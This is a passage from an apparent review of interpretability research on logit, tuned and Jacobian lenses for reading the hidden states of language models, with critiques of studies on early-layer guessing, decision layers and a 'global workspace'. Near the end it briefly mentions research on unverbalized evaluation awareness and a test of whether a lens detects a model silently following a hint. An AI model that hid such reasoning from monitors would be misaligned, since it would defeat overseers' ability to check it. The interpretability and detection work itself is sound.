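the average KL divergence of the lens's distribution from the model's final one. The target is the model's own output and not the token that actually came next, so a translator gains nothing by learning to predict text better than the model does. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators needed less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

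The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and its predictions had lower perplexity (they gave the actual next tokens more probability) in all the model families tested, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Translators usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a small loss. The loss was larger between layers with less similar covariances (rank correlation −0.78), so drift probably explains much of why the plain logit lens fails. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA.

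A trained lens could still rely on something in the state that the model ignores. To check this, Belrose and colleagues replaced the state's component along a direction with its average value and searched for the direction where this changed the lens's output most. They repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found, then made the same replacements inside the model and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model.

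In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with those from another text and checked whether the lens's and the model's predictions changed in the same way. Agreement was better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

So the tuned lens reads directions that the model depends on, but this doesn't show that the decoded token is a guess that the model goes on to refine. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class both lenses as correlational, because decoding a token doesn't test its role in the computation. They also mention a newer criticism that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and go straight to the answer.

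### Whether the early layers guess

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to argue in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that models guess the next token in early layers and refine the guess in later ones. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top token at every layer of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about 33% of the final predictions. Roughly 80% of these early guesses had changed by the last layer. Nearly all first-layer guesses from outside the thousand most frequent tokens also changed.

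Their explanation is that the hidden state in the early layers contains little information from the context and has not yet passed through the middle MLPs, where knowledge is stored, so the most common tokens are the best available guess.

But these results could come from the lens rather than the model. Suppose a state held no information about the text. The translator would then give the same distribution every time, and the one that minimises its training loss is the average of the model's final distributions. For example, suppose there are three equally common kinds of text, and the model always ends with 30% on "the" and 70% on Seattle, Paris or Rome, depending on the kind of text. The average gives "the" 30% and each city about 23%. The lens would therefore show "the" as the top guess on every text, although the model's final top guess is always a city and nothing in the state represents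 "the".

The rate of overturned guesses also fits this account. The ten most frequent tokens together make up about a third of Pythia's final predictions. If the first-layer guesses did not depend on the text, they could match the final prediction at most a third of the time, so later layers would overturn at least two thirds of them. The observed rate is 80%, as we would expect if the first-layer state contained almost no information about the next token.

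In one of two checks for a biased probe, Gupta and colleagues compared the average probability that the tuned lens gives each token with the average at the final layer, and found that they match. This rules out a lens that puts too much probability on common tokens. But a lens that defaults to the final-layer average would also pass.

For the second check, they trained a new lens for Pythia-6.9B in which "the" counted towards the loss only a thousandth as often. "The" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers. This is better evidence because it shows that the result doesn't depend only on how often training rewards that token. They also point out that every layer's translator has the same training objective, yet common tokens dominate only in the early layers. But a fallback would produce the same pattern if early states hold less information than late ones. A more direct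 check would be to give the lens an average state that doesn't correspond to any particular text and see whether the same tokens come out.

The logit lens, which adds no trained parts, gives the opposite result. In the early layers, its top tokens mostly come from outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early states. They note that nearly all of the vocabulary falls outside the top thousand, so noise would usually produce such tokens. They are probably right, but then the evidence for early guesses of common tokens depends on which lens is used. The safer conclusion is that an affine map can extract little information about the next token from the first layers.

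A test that uses no lens supports the claim that layers refine a prediction. For each layer of Pythia-6.9B, Belrose and colleagues calculated how the state would have to move to reduce the model's prediction loss, and compared this direction with what the layer wrote. At every layer, the write had a component in the loss-reducing direction at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarity was never above 0.05, but far larger than for random vectors of that size. Most of what a layer writes evidently does something else, but on the whole the layers move the state towards a better prediction.

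The decoded guesses sometimes get worse in later layers. When a prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers, their accuracy can peak at an early layer and then fall to chance by the last. Belrose and colleagues saw this in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, extending an earlier finding made with the logit lens. In these cases, the later layers changed a correct answer into one that followed the wrong examples.

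### Easy tokens and hard tokens

If later layers refine the prediction, easy tokens might need fewer layers. Belrose and colleagues measured the layer after which Pythia 12B's top guess stops changing on eleven multiple-choice tasks. On all eleven, the top guess tended to settle in later layers for questions that the model had taken longer to learn during training, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66.

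Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the model's final prediction became the lens's top token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, this happened on average at around layer 5 for determiners such as "the" and at about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

The fallback problem applies here too, because a lens that shows "the" whenever it has no information about the next token will be right early whenever the answer is "the". Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis using the last layer at which a token became the top guess and stayed there, and found the same order. They also checked how often the top guess at a given layer already matches the final prediction. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Stopping early to make the model faster would therefore change the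 prediction less often for function words and punctuation. But both checks use the tuned lens, so neither can distinguish an early decision from a default that turned out to be correct.

Token frequency is less likely to explain their results on facts, since the names in the answers are not common tokens. For prompts like "The Statue of Liberty is located in", they compared answers of one, two and three tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, a single-token answer first became the top prediction at about layer 15, whereas the first token of a longer answer did so at about layer 25. In three-token answers, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 on average, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. "York" is much easier to predict once "New" is in the text, and attention can also use the states the model computed while producing "New".

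It is less clear why the first token of a long answer should take longer than a single-token answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest the model has to anticipate the rest of the name. But the long and single-token answers come from different questions, so the long answers may be harder facts. The gap also disappeared when they looked at wrong answers.

### When a multiple-choice answer becomes fixed

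Multiple-choice questions are convenient here because only a few tokens are valid answers. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four solved examples followed by a question, such as one from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with answers A to D. In the first half of the layers, the valid letters rose to the top of the lens's ranking. In the second half, their order kept changing until the model settled on one. On a sentiment task, the lens favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

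They confirmed the two phases with activation patching, which doesn't involve a lens. While Pythia-6.9B was answering an MMLU question, they replaced the state at the last position with the state from the same layer of a sentiment question. The model still answered with a letter if they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it after the transition. In three of the four models, the tuned lens had placed the transition at nearly the same depth as patching did. In Llama3-8B, it placed the transition too late because it kept ranking tokens such as "neutral" or a lowercase letter among the top choices.

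This is good evidence that the state at the last position determines the type of answer from the middle layers on, and that before then later layers can still supply the type. It doesn't test whether the first layers guess common tokens. The only evidence for that still comes from the lens.

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) looked for where the choice between the options becomes stable. They applied the logit lens to four instruction-tuned models on 100 questions from each of four datasets, ranking only the option letters against one another. They define the hard decision layer as the one where the average rank of the option the model finally chooses improves most. The table shows where this layer was and how often the top-ranked letter was correct on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

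| Model | Hard decision layer | Relative depth | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 18 of 32 | 56% | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral, 7B | 20 of 32 | 63% | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 25 of 36 | 69% | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite 3.3, 2B | 32 of 40 | 80% | 30% | 56% | 72% |

By this definition every model has a hard decision layer, because some layer must have the largest improvement. The interesting findings are how large the jump is and how little its position moves. Each model's layer was the same on all four datasets, except that on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it was layer 23 in Llama and 33 in Granite. It didn't change with three or five options instead of four. After fine-tuning on each dataset, it stayed at layer 25 in Qwen and was at layer 18 in Llama even on SuperGPQA.

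However, only Qwen's answer seems to be determined at one layer. Llama's accuracy rises by another 17 percentage points afterwards, so Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal go too far in suggesting that the layers above this point could be removed without losing accuracy. Even in Qwen, the pattern depends on how the answer options are labelled. When the labels were i, ii, iii and iv, accuracy on a science dataset was 27% before the layer, 57% right after it and 77% at the end. With letters, accuracy was already 70% right after the layer and ended at 72%.

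The logit lens also can't show whether a model hasn't selected an answer yet or has selected one but represents it in a form that the unembedding can't read. The jump might be the point where the model turns "the second answer" into the token "B". Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that they didn't track alternative forms such as "b" or "second". When they tested math word problems with free-form answers, the top token in Qwen again settled at around layer 25, but the pattern was less distinct.

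### English in the middle layers

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2 models with prompts in other languages and found that the middle layers decoded to English words. The paper favours the explanation that the middle states represent concepts that are not words in any language, but lie closer to English tokens because the training data was mostly English. The result could also mean that the model translates the text into English, works out the answer, and translates it back.

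The logit lens can't settle this, because it can only output vocabulary tokens. If a state represented the idea of a vegetable in no particular language, the lens would still output a word for it, and in a model trained mainly on English that word would probably be "vegetables".

Later work found that the effect varies between models. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) checked whether the English equivalent of each word a model produced had appeared in the readings of earlier layers. For example, when Llama-3.1-70B continued the Dutch prompt "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own") with "groenten", the English equivalent to look for was "vegetables". Words spelled the same in both languages were counted separately, because a reading of "water" doesn't show whether the model is using Dutch or English. English equivalents were most common in Gemma-2-27b and less common in Aya-23-35B,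 which was trained on more multilingual data. This fits the idea that the training data determines which words the middle states are closest to, though the models also differ in other ways.

### What a next-token readout leaves out

A lens that matches the final output more closely isn't more useful for every purpose. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer to a factual question was correct. The inputs were simple statistics of the lens's distribution at each layer, such as its spread and the rank it gave the token the model eventually produced. For Llama 2 13B on trivia questions, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.847 with the logit lens and 0.846 with the tuned lens. Statistics from the intermediate layers also gave better predictions than those from the last layer alone, so the intermediate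 layers contain information about an answer's reliability that the final probabilities lack.

Both lenses reduce a hidden state of thousands of numbers to scores for tokens, and people usually look at only the top few. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information this loses. They gave three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions with one-word answers, such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained probes (small classifiers, mostly linear) to recover other facts about the picture from the hidden states, from the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, or from the final logits.

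In Qwen3-VL-8B, probes identified the colour of the object in question 85% of the time from the best hidden state, 62% from the two tuned-lens scores across all layers, and 14% from the final logits for "yes" and "no", compared with a chance level of 12%. The three sources ranked the same way for the number of other objects in the picture, which was irrelevant to the question. The average error was 0.60 objects from the hidden state, 1.13 from the lens scores and 1.78 from the final logits, compared with 2.00 for a simple baseline.

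Much of the loss comes from looking at just two tokens. Fedzechkina and colleagues also gave the probe a longer list of the highest final logits, with as many numbers as the two lens scores from all layers combined. From this list, the probe recovered the colour 85% of the time, as accurately as from the hidden state, and its error on the number of other objects fell to 1.27. Some questions named the colour, which made the task easier, but the probes also recovered properties that the question didn't mention. The results show that two states with the same top guess can differ in many other ways, even at the last layer. They don't show whether the model uses this information, and a yes-or-no answer may need none of it.

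## Reading what a state disposes the model to say

The logit lens and the tuned lens both decode a state as a guess about the next token, but a state can also influence words that come much later. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the token after "Needle" is "is". If the model looks up the city at "Needle", the result is used at a later position, and a good next-token readout at "Needle" would still show "is".

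In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to find words like "Seattle" in this example. The method estimates which words the model would become more likely to say, now or later, if the state moved slightly further in the direction it already points. Most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model much larger than most discussed so far.

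### From a small change to a list of words

Take the state $h_i^l$ at position $i$ after layer $l$, and add a tiny vector $\varepsilon$ to it. The layers above receive a slightly different input, and attention carries the difference to later positions. The final state therefore shifts at position $i$ and at every later position $j$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the shift is proportional to it:

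$$\Delta h_j^L \approx \frac{\partial h_j^L}{\partial h_i^l}\,\varepsilon$$

The matrix multiplying $\varepsilon$ is the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final state changes as one number in the earlier state increases.

On a single text, these slopes mix two things: the words that the state generally makes the model say, and whatever this particular text does with them. If a prompt asks for the opposite of a word, for instance, pushing the state towards "small" might make the model more likely to say "big". To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over all positions $i$, over the same and all later positions $j$, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

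$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,i,\; j \ge i,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^L}{\partial h_i^l}\right]$$

This gives one square matrix per layer, which stays the same for every text, whereas Golden's detached Jacobian holds only for the text it came from. To read a state, we multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h^l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h^l)$$

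If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, this is the logit lens.

The difference is easy to see in the two-number model, where the first number favours token A and the second favours token B. Suppose that, on average, the later layers swap the two numbers:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

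For the state (1, 0), the logit lens gives A a probability of 80%, while the Jacobian lens gives B a probability of 80%. To turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), the later layers would have to add (−1, 1), which erases A and writes B.

Each token also has its own direction at each layer, called its lens vector, which is the token's row of the matrix $W_U J_l$. Apart from the normalisation, the token's score is the dot product of this vector with the state. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the same vector with the gain of the final normalisation included. In the example, A's lens vector is (0, 1) and B's is (1, 0).

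For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues follow the change only to the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the Jacobians are largest where the two positions coincide and at certain special positions, so a small share of the position pairs largely determines the average. Even with 10 prompts instead of 1,000, the Jacobian lens beat the other two lenses in Gurnee and colleagues' tests.

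### Slopes and best guesses

The tuned lens also multiplies the state by a matrix for each layer. The two methods give different readings because a trained map captures which outputs usually accompany a state, while a slope describes the effect of a small change to the state.

Suppose the value for "spider" in a state is always either 0 or 1. A later neuron writes "eight" if the value is above 0.5, and nothing otherwise. A regression on such states gives the connection from "spider" to "eight" a weight of 1, because "eight" follows whenever "spider" is present. But the neuron's slope is zero at both values, because a tiny change to either doesn't cross the threshold. The map trained by regression therefore adds "eight" to its reading of a "spider" state, while the averaged Jacobian does not. A regression can also pick up coincidences. If a later layer fetches "eight" from another position,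 the present state may predict "eight" well without influencing it.

The two methods would agree under idealised conditions. Gurnee and colleagues, in an appendix about a related readout, cite Stein's lemma, which says that if $x$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)]$$

The left side is an average slope, and the right side is the slope from a least-squares regression of $g$ on $x$. Neither condition holds in a real model, because hidden states are not normally distributed and the output also depends on other positions.

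Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a question that required Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars and then give its colour. They say the tuned lens "skips ahead" to the answer, because it showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, while the Jacobian lens showed the intermediate steps. They chose this prompt to illustrate the difference, but they also tested the lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken word the model should compute before answering.

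| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the later layers with | The identity | A map trained to match the final output | The averaged Jacobian |
| Readings on the Mars question | Fragments such as "vah", then "Mars", then "red" | "red" at every layer from 38% on | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Finding the unspoken word | Second | Last | First |
| Matching the model's next-token distribution | Second at most depths | First | Last at most depths |

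The Jacobian lens found the unspoken word most often in all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on two-step recall questions and word associations, and by a larger one on the other four sets. The tuned lens found almost none of the unspoken words in two of the sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. On two-step questions, removing the unspoken word's direction from the state also changed the model's output about twice as much when the direction came from the Jacobian lens.

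The order is reversed in the last row, which Gurnee and colleagues regard as a feature of their method rather than a defect. That is reasonable for finding intermediate steps, but it makes the Jacobian lens unsuitable for finding out how early an observer could predict the next token.

The comparison also bears on Gupta and colleagues' argument, based on tuned-lens readings, that models guess common tokens in their first layers. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens without its constant vector gave nearly the same readings as the logit lens, so its matrix had almost no effect on the readings. The tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output at those depths therefore came from the constant vector, which is the same for every text. We would expect this if the early "guesses" are a default built into the lens, although Gupta and colleagues studied other models.

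### Three bands of depth

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and found that the readings fall into three bands. Up to about 38% of the depth, the lens shows little that makes sense. From there to about 92%, it shows words related to what the model is working on, which often stay the same over several positions. After that, it shows the token the model is about to produce. Four statistics change at roughly these depths:

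| Statistic | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis of the token scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the top token persists at nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the lens vectors occupy | Small | Large | Somewhat larger |

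Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so it is about zero when the scores look like random noise and high when a few tokens stand out from the rest. The team also compared the arrangement of the lens vectors between all pairs of layers and found three blocks of similar layers.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the middle band a workspace, after global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in the brain. The paper takes no position on whether the model has subjective experience. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two founders of the brain theory see close parallels but urge caution.

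All these measurements depend on the lens, a weakness that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The early layers may contain no words that the model could say, or they may contain words that the lens cannot read. The last row of the table is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. If the lens vectors occupy only a few dimensions, the scores of many tokens have to rise and fall together, and the lens could hardly pick out one word even if the state contained it. The upper boundary of the middle band is also a matter of judgement, since the team had no independent definition of where the band should end.

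They therefore looked for a change at 38% that doesn't depend on the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings,

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. They did this for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the resulting state had moved along the line from the state for pure B to the state for pure A. If these two states were (0, 0) and (10, 0), for example, a state at (3, 1) would have moved 30% of the way.

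In the early layers, the state moved gradually as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Even when the mixture was balanced, the states in the middle and late layers tended to favour one country, and which one depended on the sentence.

This is good evidence that something in Sonnet 4.5 changes near the lower boundary. The evidence is the match between the two depths, because any deep nonlinear network might turn a graded input into a choice at some depth. The team observed this match with one type of word. The experiment doesn't show that the earlier layers lack readable words. In fact, when the input was an unmixed country name, the lens began to show that name after only a few layers. The experiment also provides no support for the boundary at 92%.

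### Arithmetic that never reaches the output

The middle band is most interesting when its contents are unrelated to the next token. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on 3² − 2. They applied the lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly". The lower layers of the middle band gave "arithmetic" and "math", and higher layers gave "nine" and then "seven". The last few layers gave "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

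The order matches the calculation, because the model has to compute 3² = 9 before it can subtract 2. Neither 9 nor 7 appears in the prompt or the output. The logit lens also showed "nine" and then "seven", so the result doesn't depend on the averaged Jacobian. It only failed to show "arithmetic" and "math" further down.

Over many trials with similar tasks, the target word almost never appeared in the readings if the prompt didn't mention it. It appeared in a substantial fraction of trials when the model was told to think about it, and in a smaller fraction when the model was told to ignore it. Merely mentioning the target sometimes had almost as strong an effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. These tests are therefore better evidence that a state can contain unspoken results than that a model deliberately controls what its states contain.

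A longer calculation gave the same kind of sequence. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, correctly answered 49. The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking at about 71% of the depth, 42 followed about 8 percentage points later, and 49 appeared there only in the final layers. Activation patching located the steps at the same depths.

### Exchanging one word for another

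A lens can find a word in a state even if the model never uses it. To test whether the model does, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged words inside the state and let the remaining layers run. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the lens vectors of the word to remove and the word to insert, and let $V$ be the matrix with these two vectors as its columns. The method first calculates how much of each vector the state contains, then swaps the two amounts:

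$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the two amounts even if the vectors aren't orthogonal, and $\sigma$ swaps them. For example, let $v_s$ be (1, 0, 0) and $v_t$ be (0.6, 0.8, 0). The state (3.6, 0.8, 5) contains 3 units of $v_s$, 1 unit of $v_t$, and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). After the swap it contains 1 unit of $v_s$, 3 units of $v_t$, and the same remainder, so it becomes (2.8, 2.4, 5).

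In the simplest test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Sonnet 4.5 would have said "Soccer", but it said "Rugby" after the team swapped in "Rugby". Across 14 categories, the inserted word reached the model's top five next tokens in 88% of trials. The team had chosen the lens vectors for their effect on what the model says, which makes this result less surprising.

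A more demanding test started with vectors computed without the lens. The team recorded the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then split each resulting concept vector into two parts: the closest match they could build by adding non-negative multiples of 16 lens vectors, and the remainder.

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of all states that are sums of a small number of lens vectors, typically up to 25, with no negative coefficients, the J-space. The limit on the number is essential because a vocabulary has far more tokens than the stream has dimensions. With enough lens vectors and no restriction on signs, we could generally build any state.

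The part of a concept vector inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping that part put the target word in the top five in 59% of trials. Swapping the part outside did so in 5%. Those successes disappeared when the team held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in all layers, which suggests that later layers had turned the outside part back into lens vectors.

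The team scaled all the changes to the same size, so these percentages compare directions and don't reflect how much of each the model normally has. If the inside part has about 6.5% of the variance, it is normally almost four times shorter than the outside part, so the scaling made it much stronger relative to the outside part. Vectors selected for making the model say words also had an obvious advantage, because the model's task was to name the word.

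Tests avoid the second problem when they exchange a word other than the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, exchanges produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

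Swapping the unspoken word worked best at earlier layers than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This would be hard to explain if the first swap changed the answer only because the vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8". The team also repeated the comparison between inside and outside parts on 90 two-step questions. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed it in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the team held the lens coordinates fixed. The inside part's advantage was smaller than in the naming task.

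The swaps often fail. In 192 trials, the team exchanged one country, month, animal or number word for another and asked the model about a property, such as a country's capital. The answer changed to match in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed more often when the original word was only weakly present in the lens's reading, so the model was probably using some other representation in those cases.

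### Predictions that do not need the J-space

Most of a hidden state lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 lens vectors are active at a typical position in the middle band. Together they explain at most about 10% of the states' variance, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Many of these vectors belong to related words, so the number of separate ideas is smaller. When the model processed a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present anywhere in the middle band at a time, and one or two at any single layer.

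Ordinary next-token prediction often seems not to depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens's readings about as often in both tasks, so its presence didn't show whether the model was relying on it.

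Information that the model relies on can also be missing from the readings. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the readings while it did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the team asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

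The team then removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. This disrupted most next-token predictions on ordinary text much less than it disrupted answers to two-step questions. The predictions that changed tended to depend on something the model had inferred from the wider context, such as a botanist's nationality. The Jacobian lens can therefore reveal intermediate steps that next-token readouts miss, but it misses most of the processing behind most next tokens.

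### Replications and blind spots

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming but is not convinced of all the details. Nanda also worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to build a Jacobian lens from 25 prompts for Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open-weight model.

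Nanda says they replicated the core claims, but the individual results are mixed. The lens found the expected unspoken words in tests with other languages and with misspelled words, and swaps worked there too. In the item-naming task, swaps had a weak effect in the right direction. The rhyme-planning and multi-step arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of experimental mistakes or because Qwen is less capable. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken intermediate word. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. That may be right, but some of the strongest evidence from Sonnet 4.5 still hasn't been clearly confirmed in another developer's model.

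The depth bands were also less distinct in Qwen. Nanda saw four or five, including two or three in the middle of the model that partly overlapped. Other researchers have still begun to use the boundaries from the Anthropic paper. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averages its readings over the layers at 38–92% of another model's depth, and *U-Space* (2026) reads all its models at two thirds of their depth. Neither choice is independent evidence that the bands lie at the same depths in other models.

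A LessWrong post, *J-Lens*, measured how highly each lens ranked the token that GPT-2 went on to predict. The logit lens ranked it higher than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The post's author, a self-described beginner, reports this as a failed replication, but it is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the Jacobian lens is worst at predicting the next token. The post didn't test unspoken intermediate words or swaps.

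Its second result is more awkward for the Jacobian lens, which also did worse than the logit lens at predicting the tokens one to five places further on. We might have expected it to do better there because its average includes effects on later positions, although a lens that shows what a state generally disposes a model to say doesn't have to predict the actual continuation of a text. GPT-2 is an unfavourable test for the Jacobian lens, since it is small and the logit lens works unusually well on it. The early readings also depended heavily on how the author calculated the average. Excluding the first 32 positions of each text improved the typical rank of the correct token in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, still far behind the logit lens.

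There is better evidence that the original method misses some content in early layers. A variant called the R-lens changes how the calculation works backwards through the layers to limit the build-up of errors. The Alignment Forum post *R-lens* found that this variant recovered unspoken intermediate words more often than the Jacobian lens in all but the smallest models tested. The improvement also held on average over the first half of the layers. That range extends past 38% of the depth, so the result doesn't show how much readable content the earliest layers have. But the improvement does make it risky to treat a blank or noisy reading as evidence that a state contains no words.

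Another limit is that each lens vector belongs to one token, so a word that the tokenizer splits has no vector of its own. "Photosynthesis" showed up only as "phot", and a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried a partial remedy, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word, averaged the model's states at the end of these passages, and calculated the direction that best separates these states from those for other words. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens became much worse as words got longer. But the template lens is closer to a regression, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

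Nobody has measured how often the Jacobian lens shows words that have no role in the model's computation. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of some readings and haven't studied these systematically. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. One reader of the review tested whether a lens for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 could detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens produced no false signs of concealment in control texts, but it scored only 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that just looks at which words occur in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

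## Measuring the length, direction and dimension of hidden states

A lens translates a hidden state into words, so the result depends partly on how the lens translates. Because hidden states are vectors, we can also measure their length, their direction and how widely a set of them spreads out, without decoding them. These measurements show where in the model the states change, but a direction can be large or stable without the model using it.

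### Why hidden states get longer

The length, or norm, of a hidden state is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, each layer makes the hidden state about 4.5% longer at most token positions. This growth is steady only from layer 5 to layer 41, where it multiplies the length by about 4.9. The same rate over all 48 layers would multiply it by $1.045^{48} \approx 8.3$. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) also reports growth in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

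The residual stream is a running sum, so we should expect it to grow somewhat. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works through a simple case in which every layer writes an independent random vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up on average, so after $L$ layers the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. For 48 layers this is about 7, not far from the 8.3 that growth of 4.5% per layer would give. But growth in the simple case slows down, because the second write lengthens the stream by 41% and the last by only 1%. Later layers have to write longer vectors to keep the stream growing by 4.5% per layer.

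This is puzzling because normalisation removes the stream's length from every sublayer's input, so a longer stream doesn't automatically lead to longer writes. The growth seems to come from the weights. When the MLPs of GPT-2 XL receive random vectors of a fixed size, their outputs get longer with depth, and from layer 30 to layer 43 they grow about as fast as the real writes.

Later layers may need longer writes to have the same effect. A write of length 1, at right angles to a stream of length 10, turns the stream by 5.7 degrees. If the stream has a length of 80, the same write turns it by only 0.7 degrees, and a layer would need a write of length 8 to turn it by 5.7 degrees. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that a layer can match the stream's length only on average, so its write is relatively too weak where the stream is unusually long and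 too strong where it is short.

The growth might also help the model get rid of old information. To delete an earlier write, a layer would have to add its exact negative, which is hard when the layer has no access to the stream's length. It's easier to add longer new writes that outweigh the old one. This is a reasonable guess, but the length measurements don't test it.

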